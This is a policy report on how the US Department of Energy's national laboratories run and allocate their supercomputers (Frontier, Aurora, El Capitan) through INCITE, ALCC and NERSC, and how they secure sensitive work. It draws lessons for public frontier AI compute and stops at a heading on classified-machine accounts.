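# What National Laboratory Supercomputing Suggests for Public Frontier AI Compute

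## What are national lab supercomputers, and who runs them?

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) owns some of the fastest computers in the world. It keeps them at its national laboratories, a group of 17 research centres. Some of these, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began as part of the Second World War project to build an atomic bomb. A supercomputer consists of thousands of computers, or nodes, that work on one problem at the same time. Scientists use the laboratories' machines mostly to simulate things they cannot easily test or observe, such as a changing climate, a failing jet engine or an exploding nuclear warhead. Increasingly, they also use them to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Some people now want governments to supply computing for AI research in a similar way, and some want the laboratories to build advanced AI models of their own.

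### Government property, private managers

The government owns the laboratories, but outside organisations run nearly all of them under management and operating contracts with DOE. UChicago Argonne, a company owned by the University of Chicago, runs Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. UT-Battelle, a partnership of the University of Tennessee and the research non-profit Battelle, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The one exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government also runs, according to the laboratory directors' council, NLDC (2021).

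The arrangement dates from the wartime Manhattan Project, whose managers needed leading scientists quickly and turned to universities and companies to find them. Congress kept the model for peacetime in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as the DOE Office of Science explains in *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. DOE sets the research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor manages the laboratory from day to day.

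The usual argument for the system is that it helps with hiring. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) that many federal limits on pay and recruitment do not apply to contractors, so a laboratory can recruit scientists who would not take a government job. The Department of Energy (DOE) adds, in its description of the *Office of Laboratory Policy*, that it can replace a contractor without breaking up the laboratory. It also calls the system cheap, since fees average less than 3.5 percent of annual operating costs, and less than 1 percent at the Office of Science's laboratories. But DOE is defending its own system, and the public pays these management fees on top of the operating costs.

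Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are federally funded research and development centres. According to the Congressional Research Service, such a centre may see sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor would not. In return, it must be free of conflicts of interest, disclose its activities to its sponsoring agency and never use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Federal rules also reserve these centres for work that neither the government's own staff nor the private sector can do as effectively. This makes it harder to justify having a laboratory build a general-purpose AI model, because private companies already build the most capable ones.

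The contracts run for up to five years at a time, and DOE can renew them repeatedly. In 2021 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was still working under a contract from 1964. At least every five years, DOE reviews whether it still needs each centre, and it decides case by case whether to extend a contract or invite competing bids.

### Open science and nuclear weapons

The big computers belong to two separate parts of DOE. The Office of Science pays for most of the department's basic research and oversees 10 of the 17 laboratories. Congress gave DOE's science programmes $8.24 billion for fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). The office runs its large computing centres at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley as user facilities, which researchers from universities and companies can apply to use.

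The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and their largest computers serve the weapons programme. The remaining four laboratories come under other offices of the Department of Energy (DOE). According to *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, the department keeps separate systems for open science, for controlled unclassified information (material that is not secret but that the law still protects) and for classified data.

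Weapons designers used computers from the early 1950s, but for decades the programs could be fairly crude because an underground explosion would show whether a design worked. The United States stopped testing in 1992. The laboratories were left responsible for warheads that would age in service, which nobody had planned for, and many of the people who understood them were close to retirement. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1994, Congress adopted a strategy of judging the weapons through science and simulation. In 1995 Vic Reis, the DOE official in charge of defence programmes, and Gil Weigand of Sandia led the launch of the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, a joint programme of the three weapons laboratories.

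The program's founders based its computing target on the simulations they needed to run. The laboratories calculated that to begin moving from two-dimensional to three-dimensional simulations, they would need a computer capable of 100 trillion operations per second, roughly 10,000 times more than they had. They gave themselves about ten years to get there. According to the Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023), a history by staff of the three laboratories, the computer industry was badly placed to help. Government orders for large computers had fallen after the Cold War, and personal computers had taken over the market. Thinking Machines, which made the first parallel computer to do weapons work at Los Alamos, went bankrupt, and Silicon Graphics bought Cray Research, the leading supercomputer maker of the 1980s, in 1996.

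The weapons programme therefore had to pay to develop the machines as well as buy them. It worked with manufacturers on systems that linked thousands of mass-market processors, which were weaker than specialised chips but improving much faster. ASCI Red, the first computer to reach a trillion operations per second, arrived in 1996, and ASCI Purple met the 100-trillion target in 2005. Russell (2015), in *'ASCI' Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective*, credited the weapons effort with driving much of American supercomputing for some time.

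Simulation replaced nuclear testing in combination with other evidence. The laboratories check their programs against records of past nuclear tests and against new experiments, some at facilities the Department of Energy built for the purpose, such as the giant laser at Livermore. The department presents the outcome as a success, and the machines' speeds are public. Outsiders are less able to judge the larger claim that the simulations are good enough to justify confidence in the weapons, because so much of the evidence is secret.

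### The 2004 Act

Competition from Japan spurred American supercomputing for open science. The Japanese government had funded the Earth Simulator, a custom-built machine for problems such as climate modelling, and by 2004 it was the fastest computer in the world. American agencies had preferred commercial components, which cost less but performed poorly on some kinds of research problems.

Congress responded with the *Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004*, Public Law 108-423. It defined a "Leadership System" as one of the world's most advanced computers for solving scientific and engineering problems, and it ordered the Secretary of Energy to set up at least one facility to run such systems. The Secretary must give access "on a competitive, merit-reviewed basis" to researchers in American industry, universities, national laboratories and other federal agencies.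 Congress authorised $165 million over three years, but an authorisation only permits later spending, so the money depended on each year's budget.

Under the Act's definitions, the Secretary acts through the Director of the Office of Science, so the duty to share applies only to that office's machines. The Act does not open the NNSA's weapons computers to outsiders.

DOE had already begun some of this sharing when the House Committee on Science wrote its 2004 report on the bill. The committee welcomed DOE's recent moves to offer computing time to scientists whom the department did not otherwise fund, and asked for more. It wanted machines that would rank among the top few in the world, both on standard speed tests and on the programs that researchers actually run. It warned that hardware would achieve little without software, data storage and mathematical work to go with it. A member named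 Sherman proposed an amendment calling for studies of the ethical and legal implications of creating AI, then withdrew it.

### The machines in late 2026

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a very large set of equations, a test known as Linpack. The top speeds are measured in exaflops, or billions of billions (10^18) of operations per second. China's LineShine leads at 2.198 exaflops. DOE machines hold the next three places, Xinhua reported in *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The speeds below come from Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*, which covered the June list, and the top ten did not change in November.

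| Machine | Laboratory | Part of DOE | Measured speed | World rank | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, California | NNSA | 1.809 exaflops | 2 | Entered the list at number 1 in November 2024 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Office of Science | 1.353 exaflops | 3 | Unveiled in 2022, the first US exascale machine |
| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois | Office of Science | 1.012 exaflops | 4 | Ranked number 2 by June 2024 |

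El Capitan is dedicated to classified weapons work, while Frontier and Aurora serve open science. Researchers get time on Frontier and Aurora largely through INCITE, a yearly competition (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027*). Newer machines built with AI in mind are also arriving, including Lux, which entered the TOP500 list at number 14 in November 2026 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

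These machines take years to plan, and they arrive late. DOE expected to have all three exascale systems between 2021 and 2023, but GIXtools' *El Capitan retains No. 1 supercomputer ranking* dates El Capitan's debut in the ranking to November 2024. El Capitan's measured speed is also well below the 2.821 exaflops that Livermore gives as its capability. Some gap is normal, because a theoretical peak assumes that every chip is always busy.

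All three get most of their speed from graphics processing units (GPUs) or closely related chips. These chips do many simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor handles complicated tasks largely in order. Engineers first designed GPUs for video games. Oak Ridge researchers worked with the chip company Nvidia to adapt them for science, and in 2012 their Titan supercomputer became the fastest in the world, as Das (2024) recounts in *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy*. AI developers use the same kind of chip, so a machine that DOE bought for physics can also train AI models.

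### A bomb program that now crashes cars

The Office of Science and the NNSA often buy related hardware. In 2018, Livermore's Sierra, used for weapons work, and Oak Ridge's Summit, used for open science, were sister machines. Software can also be dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and military or harmful ends. Livermore's DYNA3D program is an example.

In the mid-1970s Livermore was designing a nuclear bomb for aircraft to drop from low altitude. It would hit the ground at about 40 metres per second (90 miles an hour) and must not explode on impact, because the pilot needed time to get away. No software could simulate such a collision in three dimensions, Benson (2007) recalls in *The History of LS-DYNA*. John Hallquist, a mechanical engineer, wrote a program that could in 1976, and for a while he was its only developer. The method, which is the same for a bomb casing and a car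 bonnet, divides an object into a mesh of small connected pieces, calculates the forces on each piece during a tiny slice of time, moves the pieces accordingly, and repeats until the collision is over.

Livermore classified its weapons simulations but not the program, DYNA3D. It issued a public manual in August 1976 and put DYNA3D into the public domain in 1978, after France requested the source code. By 1994 General Motors, Chrysler, Volkswagen, Porsche and others were using it or a descendant, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Making jet engines fail, life jackets float, and cars crash by computer*. A physical crash test then cost between $50,000 and $750,000. One small electric-car maker used DYNA3D to design a battery tray in two weeks for about $25,000, instead of the six months and hundreds of thousands of dollars it would have expected to spend. Brewers have since used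 the program to design cans, and surgeons have used it to understand how blood flows through the heart, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Big Ideas Labs Looks at DYNA3D* (2024).

Livermore recruited companies to try out the program, which benefited the companies and gave the military better software. The laboratory could share the program this openly because the secrets were in the data on a particular weapon's shape and materials, which it could keep to itself.

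### AI terms and the two proposals

Training an AI model means running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. The resulting numbers are called model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. The weights hold harmless and dangerous knowledge together, so a laboratory cannot publish the useful part and keep the rest secret the way Livermore did.

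A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and developers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. A computer that sustained one exaflop for a day would perform about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. This figure is only a rough guide to training, which usually uses shorter, less precise numbers than the Linpack test. A frontier model is among the most capable yet built.

Two proposals for public AI compute draw on the laboratories' experience. Public AI compute is computing for AI that a government owns or pays for and opens to researchers or other users. The American programme of this kind is the National AI Research Resource, which offers researchers computing, data and models.

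The more ambitious proposal is for government to develop frontier models itself, perhaps inside the laboratories. *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) describes an early, narrower version that laboratory staff put forward in 2023. They wanted to build foundation models, general-purpose systems like the one behind ChatGPT, for problems in science and national security. They thought this would take a "moonshot" level of effort, and Rick Stevens of Argonne said the initiative could be several times the size of DOE's $1.8 billion project to prepare for exascale computing. DOE had taken no official position. Stevens doubted that the department should lead on monitoring and regulating AI.

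Running public AI compute mostly means sharing it, which involves choosing among many applicants, helping newcomers use an unfamiliar machine and keeping the system busy. Most users will want to publish their results, so secrecy matters less, though a public service still has to watch for misuse. The Office of Science has done this kind of work for two decades.

A government project to build a frontier model would need a large part of a machine, perhaps for months. The model's weights would need protection for as long as they remained dangerous or valuable, and the project would have to compete with AI companies for some of its staff. The NNSA's laboratories have long experience of guarding secrets on big computers, but those secrets concern weapons that very few people handle, whereas the government would presumably want many people to use its model.

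## Who gets time on the machines?

Unlike most research funders, which award money, the centres that run DOE's largest open-science computers award computing time, in grants called allocations. Allocations are measured in node-hours, and a node-hour is one node working for one hour. Frontier has 9,856 nodes, each with four GPUs and one ordinary processor, so an hour of the whole machine is 9,856 node-hours.

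Argonne and Oak Ridge each run a leadership computing facility, a name DOE took from the 2004 Act. Three programmes allocate time on their machines. Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar gave applicants the current split between the programmes in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*.

| Programme | Share of time | Who chooses | Purpose | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) | Up to 60% | Managers of the two facilities, guided by outside reviewers | Very large projects in any field | Once a year |
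| ALCC (ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge) | About 30% | DOE officials, guided by outside reviewers | DOE priorities, national emergencies, new users | Once a year |
| Director's Discretionary | 10% | Managers of each facility | Preparing software, and the facility's own goals | All year |

Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) is the part of the Office of Science that pays for the computers. Its officials choose ALCC projects with colleagues from elsewhere in DOE. INCITE projects are chosen by laboratory staff, who work for the contractors rather than the government.

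Discretionary awards are small, up to thousands of node-hours, but they let newcomers test how well their software runs on a big machine. INCITE applicants are expected to show this, so the facilities advise requesting a discretionary award at least two months before the INCITE deadline.

### How INCITE judges a proposal

INCITE applications for 2027 opened on 8 April 2026 and closed on 15 June, though teams renewing an existing award had until 20 July. INCITE planned to notify applicants in November and start projects on 1 February 2027, seven and a half months after the deadline for new proposals.

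The main part of an application is a project description of up to 15 pages. According to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, about four pages usually cover why the research matters, six cover its goals and five cover the computing. The team must also submit a table of milestones that shows how many node-hours each will take. To be eligible, it must show that it already has money for salaries and other costs, because INCITE provides only computer time, data storage and staff support.

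Panels of scientists, one for each broad discipline, then review the proposals. One main reviewer and two others read each proposal before the panel meets to rate and rank them all. At least half of the panel members hold senior posts or fellowships, and 10 to 15 percent usually work outside the United States, according to INCITE's published policies (2024). Applicants do not learn who their reviewers were. Reviewers with a conflict of interest take no part in discussing or rating the proposal concerned. The 2026 awards had 109 reviewers, and a separate data and AI panel could also assess a proposal.

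INCITE (2026) publishes the questions it asks its review panels. Reviewers consider how important the problem is, how original the research is, whether the methods will work, how qualified the team is and whether it has asked for a reasonable amount of time. They rate each proposal Excellent, Very Good, Good or Poor. The Poor rating covers work that is "better suited for another system", so reviewers can mark down a sound project because a smaller computer would do.

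Meanwhile, computing specialists, including at least one from each facility, check whether the team needs the machine and is ready to use it. The main evidence is how well the software "scales", meaning how much faster it runs on more nodes. Ideally, a calculation that takes ten hours on 100 nodes would take one hour on 1,000, but nodes spend time exchanging data and waiting for one another, so the gain is smaller, and badly designed software can gain almost nothing. Applicants run their own programs on more and more nodes and report the timings.

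INCITE generally wants projects whose main calculations use at least 20 percent of a machine or of one of its resources, such as memory. On Frontier, 20 percent of the machine is nearly 2,000 nodes. A large collection of separate, smaller calculations can also qualify, but only if the team could not finish it in a reasonable time elsewhere. INCITE warns in its guidance that bundling small jobs just to reach the threshold does not count.

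Scientific impact matters most, and a good technical report is not enough by itself to win an award. A strong proposal can still be rejected because of a bad technical report. The team may then get a discretionary award to improve its software and apply again.

The awards committee consists of the directors of the two facilities, their directors of science, the INCITE manager and other senior managers. It starts from the panels' rankings and decides how much time each project should get. When there is not enough computing time, the committee can cut individual requests to fit in more projects. It tries to leave each project enough to achieve something significant, which is one reason applicants have to link their calculations to milestones. The published rules also let it weigh other considerations, such as, in the 2024 version, encouraging underrepresented communities to use supercomputers.

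DOE must then approve the projects. Berrill and colleagues mentioned this step in their presentation but gave no criteria for approval. The 2024 policies described a lighter role for DOE, in which INCITE's manager briefed the department on the awards.

Unsuccessful applicants receive the reviewers' reports but not their ratings or rankings. They can appeal over a clerical or procedural mistake, but not on the grounds that the reviewers misjudged the science.

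The facilities assign each winning team a specialist, usually with a doctorate, who helps it use the machine. Each specialist looks after four or five projects. Teams report every quarter, and the facilities can take time back from a project that is using far too little of its allocation. INCITE keeps no time in reserve. A team that uses up its award early can continue, but its jobs get lower priority in the queue.

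### The 2026 round

INCITE received 142 proposals for 2026 and accepted 75, according to Berrill and colleagues, though INCITE (2025) reported 143 proposals in its press release. Teams could also apply for time on Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne that INCITE no longer offers for 2027.

| Machine | Node-hours requested | Node-hours awarded | Requested ÷ awarded | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
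| Frontier | 82 million | 37 million | 2.2 | 50 |
| Aurora | 53 million | 29.3 million | 1.8 | 37 |
| Polaris | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 2.8 | 15 |

The projects add up to more than 75 because 27 teams used two machines and three used all of them.

Reviewers judged 88 percent of the proposals, about 125, to be meritorious. If all 75 awards went to proposals in this group, INCITE turned down about 50 that its reviewers thought deserved time. Those 50 made up two in five of the meritorious proposals and about three-quarters of all refusals, so most of the rejected teams lost out because there wasn't enough machine time.

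INCITE accepted 19 of 20 renewals from existing users but only 56 of 122 new proposals, or 46 percent. This comparison overstates the renewals' advantage, because a team needs the INCITE manager's permission to apply for renewal. The 46 percent was also high for new proposals, since INCITE has historically accepted only a quarter to a third of them. However, competition has increased since 2024, when HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* reported 108 proposals for the same number of awards, 75.

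The DOE Office of Science's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request to Congress, put demand for 2025 INCITE time at three times the supply and described demand as still growing. In the 2026 figures, demand was about twice the supply across all three machines. Requests did grow, from 103.5 million node-hours in 2024 to about 142 million in 2026. But these ratios are only a rough guide to need, because applicants who expect a cut have a reason to ask for more than they want.

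The same presentation lists an average Frontier award of 827,000 node-hours, but 37 million node-hours divided among 50 projects is 740,000 each. The averages for Aurora and Polaris are also higher than their totals imply. The median Frontier award was 700,000 node-hours. An award of 740,000 would occupy all of Frontier for just over three days, although a team would normally spread it over a year.

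Berrill and colleagues told applicants that an average award is worth several million dollars. The budget is roughly consistent with this. Congress gave the two facilities $513 million for fiscal year 2026, and 60 percent of that, divided among 75 projects, is about $4.1 million each. This somewhat overstates the running cost, because the budget also helps pay for the next machines.

The winners included astronomers, engineers and drug researchers. Rommie Amaro of the University of California, San Diego, received 1.2 million node-hours on Frontier to simulate a protein on the surface of HIV. Michael Borghi of NASA received time on both Frontier and Aurora to study how gas flows through turbomachinery, the kind of equipment found in jet engines. A team led from the University of Michigan received a million node-hours on Aurora to build AI foundation models for materials science. Some AI research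 therefore already competes with simulation for time on these machines, and INCITE encourages AI projects to apply.

### Foreigners, newcomers and companies

The 2004 Act required DOE to open its leadership machines to American researchers. INCITE accepts applications from anywhere in the world. It judges foreign teams on the same criteria as domestic ones, and encourages but does not require them to work with Americans. Applicants do not need DOE funding, and their research does not need to serve DOE's mission.

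One of the largest 2026 awards on Aurora, 1.3 million node-hours, went to a project to build AI models for designing drugs that act on RNA. The award notice (INCITE, 2026) lists Jean-Philip Piquemal of Sorbonne University in Paris as the project's leader, with colleagues from the Sorbonne and the company Qubit Pharmaceuticals. The press release instead credits the award to a Qubit researcher, Anouar Benali. American taxpayers pay for this computing and get access to the results when the team publishes them. That exchange is reasonable for basic science but harder to defend when the research has commercial or military value, since a foreign competitor can read the paper too.

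INCITE sets aside at least 10 percent of its time for researchers who earned their doctorates within the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project. Their proposals go through the same reviews as everyone else's, and the managers then consider them separately. For 2026, 13 projects (14 according to the press release) received 16 percent of INCITE's time through this track.

Even so, early-career researchers were less likely to win. Of the 37 who applied, 13 (35 percent) received awards, compared with about 51 percent of the other new proposals. Quality does not obviously explain the gap, because reviewers gave high or middling merit ratings to 33 of the 37, a similar proportion to the field as a whole. The separate track may have helped some of the 13, but it did not close the gap.

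Companies can apply as well. Noah Mandell of Type One Energy, a fusion company, received 1.1 million node-hours on Frontier for work on a planned pilot power plant. INCITE charges nothing for research that the team intends to publish. A company that wants to keep its results private must pay the full cost of the time, which would be millions of dollars for an average award, and its proposal must still pass the same peer review.

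The charge applies when users keep their results secret. A company that publishes its findings can get free time even if it uses its own confidential software or data. Federal rules bar some material from the machines altogether, including classified information.

### Time for the government's own priorities

ALCC is for research that DOE itself wants. Its call for proposals emphasises risky projects that could greatly advance the department's mission, responses to national emergencies, and work that brings new users to the largest computers. Academic, industrial and government researchers can apply, with or without DOE funding. For the year from July 2026, the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* offered about 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora, plus time on smaller machines.

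Outside scientists and computing specialists review the proposals, as they do for INCITE, but DOE programme managers make the final selection and consider the department's priorities. A proposal can therefore lose to one that reviewers rated lower but that better fits those priorities. The 2025–26 round gave more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, and the Office of Science told Congress that demand was five times the supply.

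ALCC is also stricter about unused time. INCITE's managers talk to a project's leader before taking time back, whereas ALCC applies a formula twice a year, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*. On 1 March 2027, two-thirds of the way through the allocation year, a project that has used less than a quarter of its time will lose half of what remains. A team that had used 200,000 of its million node-hours, for example, would lose 400,000. Project leaders can ask for an exemption. The formula frees time for others, but it is hard on teams that do most of their computing late in the year, perhaps because they are waiting for experimental data.

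The Office of Science's third computing centre, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) at Lawrence Berkeley, gives 80 percent of its time to what it calls mission science, 10 percent to ALCC and 10 percent to a director's reserve. Every proposal must support the Office of Science's mission. Applicants choose the Office of Science programme that fits their work, such as fusion or nuclear physics, and that programme's officials award time from their own pool. Most of that time goes to teams the office already funds.

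This makes NERSC faster and much broader than INCITE. For 2026, teams applied to NERSC by 6 October 2025, were due an answer in the week of 15 December and could start on 21 January. The DOE Office of Science's *Accessing ASCR Facilities* compares the programmes through 2015. That year, NERSC's mission programme made 634 awards and INCITE made 56, but the average INCITE award was about 27 times larger. Requests for time at NERSC also exceed capacity, by a factor of three to ten each year.

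At NERSC, the official who funds a project also decides on its computing time, so a team is less likely to receive money for research it cannot carry out. But someone with a good idea outside DOE's interests has little chance of getting time.

The NNSA holds no open competition for time on its classified computers. Its three laboratories share the time according to what the weapons programme needs. This is sensible for machines that serve one customer, because simulations of a worrying fault in an ageing warhead should not have to wait for an annual contest. But outsiders have no equivalent of INCITE's figures to show which calculations got time, which did not, and how far each laboratory's requests exceeded its share. Some of this has to stay secret, since a list of simulations could reveal which warheads have problems. As a result, the public evidence about how well the laboratories share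 out time comes almost entirely from the open-science side.

### Emergencies

A yearly competition is a poor way to respond to a crisis. After Hurricane Katrina, the Office of Science gave the US Army Corps of Engineers computing time to calculate storm surges. In 2009 it presented that work as a model for ALCC, which at the time accepted proposals year-round (DOE Office of Science, 2009). ALCC still lists national emergencies among its purposes, but its main competition now has a single deadline. For the current year, applicants had to submit by 26 January 2026 and wait until late May for a decision.

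When COVID-19 arrived, the government instead helped set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the White House announced in March 2020. DOE, the National Science Foundation and IBM had put it together in about a week. Members offered time on their own computers, and researchers anywhere could apply to all of them through one website. Reviewers considered short proposals as they came in, aiming to decide in days, and matched each successful project with a suitable machine. The consortium grew to 43 members, including companies, universities and government laboratories, with a combined capacity of around 600 petaflops (0.6 exaflops), and supported more than 100 projects.

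The consortium could move quickly partly because its reviewers had an easier job than INCITE's. All the proposals were about one disease, so reviewers did not have to weigh virus research against astronomy. They also did not have to take computing time away from anyone, because members had volunteered it. A standing programme cannot count on either condition, but it could adopt the consortium's shorter forms and rolling deadline for small awards.

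### What merit review rewards

INCITE's process favours researchers who have succeeded before. Reviewers consider the project leader's scientific reputation, and the description of an Excellent proposal calls for a team of "the top experts in this field". The team also needs existing funding, which usually means that it has already won another competition, and software that runs well on thousands of nodes, which can take years to write. These criteria also make it likely that the team will use the time well.

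The facilities try to offset this. Small discretionary awards let outsiders prepare, the early-career track reserves some time, and every winner gets expert help. INCITE (2026) also assesses readiness separately from scientific merit, so a weak benchmark need not lower the panel's opinion of the idea. But a researcher with a promising idea and no grant still cannot enter.

Reviewers also have to predict the impact of research that nobody has done yet. When 88 percent of proposals pass the test of merit and there is room for just over half, small differences in opinion probably decide many cases, and another panel might have chosen different proposals. Each panel ranks proposals in its own discipline, so the committee also has to compare the best astrophysics with the best chemistry. The published rules give no formula for this, so the managers rely on their own judgement.

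INCITE does not give priority to research that the country needs soon, and it has little to offer a project that needs a modest amount of computing, however valuable the project is. The published questions for reviewers also do not cover whether anyone could misuse the results. That omission has probably done little harm for most of the physics and engineering on these machines, but AI models for biology and chemistry now go through the same process.

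Staffing, as well as hardware, may limit the number of awards. INCITE made 75 awards for both 2024 and 2026, although applications rose by about a third. The awards committee aims to give each project proper support, and at four or five projects per specialist, 75 projects need 15 to 19 specialists. Halving allocations to double the number of projects would require more specialists, even without another computer.

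## How is sensitive work kept secure?

The laboratories protect sensitive work mainly by isolating it. They sort information by how much damage its release could do. Each class has its own storage, network and list of approved users, and often its own computers. The weapons designers at Livermore and the astronomers on Frontier use similar hardware, but the designers' computers are on a network that outsiders cannot reach.

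### What counts as sensitive

Most research on Frontier and Aurora is open. The researchers intend to publish it, and the facilities mainly protect it against loss and tampering.

Controlled unclassified information, which includes medical records and export-controlled technology, needs more care. The main export rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items designed for military use, and the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use technology. Under both, showing controlled technical data to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. Failing to protect a file on a supercomputer with users from many countries could therefore break the law.

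Two kinds of nuclear information are tightly controlled even when unclassified. Unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI) includes security arrangements at a plant that handles bomb material. Naval nuclear propulsion information (NNPI) concerns the reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers, and some of it is classified. Berkeley Lab's policy sets rules for handling personal, proprietary and export-controlled information, but prohibits UCNI, NNPI and anything classified.

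In most fields, information becomes classified when an authorised official decides that its release would damage national security and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how serious the damage would be. Nuclear weapons information needs no such decision. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. People call it "born secret" because it is classified as soon as it exists, whoever produced it.

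In 1979 the government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had no security clearance and worked from interviews and public sources. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the government can keep secret what private citizens work out for themselves.

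A simulation of a real warhead produces Restricted Data as it runs, even if the software is public, as DYNA3D was. Laboratory staff therefore cannot run the simulation on an open machine and decide afterwards whether the results are secret.

### Livermore's three zones

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) runs computers for every class of information, and LLNL publishes what each of its main zones may hold.

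| Zone | What it may hold | How users connect |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration zone | Open research, export-controlled information and most controlled unclassified information, but no UCNI or NNPI | Mostly over the public internet |
| Restricted zone | All of that, plus UCNI and unclassified NNPI | Through Livermore's private network or an equivalent one at Los Alamos or Sandia |
| Secure Compute Facility | Classified information up to Secret Restricted Data | Through a separate classified network |

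The Secure Compute Facility is physically isolated from the other two zones. It may also hold material from two Sigmas, the numbered categories DOE uses for especially sensitive weapons data. Sigma 15 concerns the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, and Sigma 18 covers design information that would help another country build a proven American weapon. The facility can hold material classified up to Secret, but not Top Secret.

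Livermore does not let users log in from a collaboration-zone machine to a restricted-zone one, according to LLNL's *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*. Someone who breaks into the more exposed collaboration zone therefore cannot simply move on to the more sensitive restricted zone.

Most of Livermore's unclassified computers used to share a single zone. When Livermore announced that it would split the zone, one aim was easier access for outside users, including citizens of countries that DOE considers sensitive. After the restricted files moved out, users of the collaboration zone no longer needed a virtual private network, an encrypted connection into the laboratory. Separating sensitive files can thus make a computer more open, because its managers no longer have to protect everything on it as if it were the most sensitive file.

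The arrangement is also expensive because Livermore has to provide similar services several times over. The restricted zone gets only smaller computers, and people who work in more than one zone have to keep track of which files may go where.

Even a physically isolated network is not perfectly safe, since people still have to bring software and data into it. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that much of the AI work around the weapons programme, such as preparing data and training models, often happens in less restricted places. An intruder there might steal commercial AI secrets and also learn something about nuclear work.

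### What the open machines may not hold

Berrill and colleagues told INCITE applicants that certain kinds of information cannot go on Frontier or Aurora:

- personally identifiable information;
- classified or national security information;
- unclassified controlled nuclear information;
- naval nuclear propulsion information;
- information about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or other weapons of mass destruction.

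The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs Frontier, forbids people to store or process national security information on its systems, or to use them to reach it remotely. But OLCF makes the owners of information responsible for classifying it correctly, and project leaders must know whether their work will generate any prohibited information. Staff review projects for export-control problems, but they cannot inspect every file, and a researcher who misunderstands the rules may not realise there is anything to report.

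INCITE applicants may use export-controlled software and input data, but they must leave the details out of their proposals, which outside reviewers read. NERSC, Berkeley's open computing centre, is stricter in one respect, because it bars any military or defence end use of its computers, even when the information involved is not sensitive.

A list like this works best when someone can tell in advance what a calculation is about, as with a warhead simulation, which is plainly forbidden. Training an AI model on published biology papers involves no obviously forbidden input, yet the model might learn to help with both vaccines and weapons. The rule against information about developing weapons would apply if the model gave someone such information, but by then the training would be over.

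### Getting an account on an open machine

Even after a team wins an allocation, each member needs an account to get access, and the facilities check who that person is and where they come from.

The researcher's institution must first have an agreement with the laboratory's contractor, such as UT-Battelle at Oak Ridge. The researcher then applies individually. At Argonne's leadership computing facility (ALCF), the form asks for the applicant's project, employer, addresses and citizenship, and the project leader has to approve the request before staff process it. Project leaders are the people most likely to know when someone has left the team, and a May 2026 addendum to the access agreement also makes them responsible for maintaining accounts and for the approvals that foreign members need (ALCF, 2026).

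Foreign nationals need separate authorisation under DOE Order 142.3, which is part of the contract for running Argonne. They supply a passport number, immigration documents and a CV, according to ALCF's *What you need to do*. OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* told foreign applicants in early 2021 that they should expect approval 15 to 35 days after answering Oak Ridge's request for information. Oak Ridge refuses applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and forbids other users from doing work on their behalf. China and Russia are not on that list, so their citizens are reviewed rather than automatically refused.

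For some systems, Oak Ridge staff then check the applicant's identity and confirm that he or she has the login token. Applicants can do this by video call, according to OLCF's *Documents and Forms*. Users log in with a personal PIN and a constantly changing code from the token, so a thief who steals only the token or only the PIN cannot log in.

Users promise to try to publish their results and to follow export-control law. They have no right to privacy on the system, and UT-Battelle can read their files and messages without notice and pass them to investigators. The government's right to see this information lasts for three years after a user's access ends. Users must reapply each year, and OLCF disables any account that goes unused for six months.

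These checks take little time for American researchers. A foreign researcher may wait several weeks, though that is short compared with the months INCITE takes to choose projects. The delay matters more in an emergency. A programme that judged proposals in days, as the COVID-19 consortium aimed to, would also need faster account approvals.

### Getting an account on a classified machine

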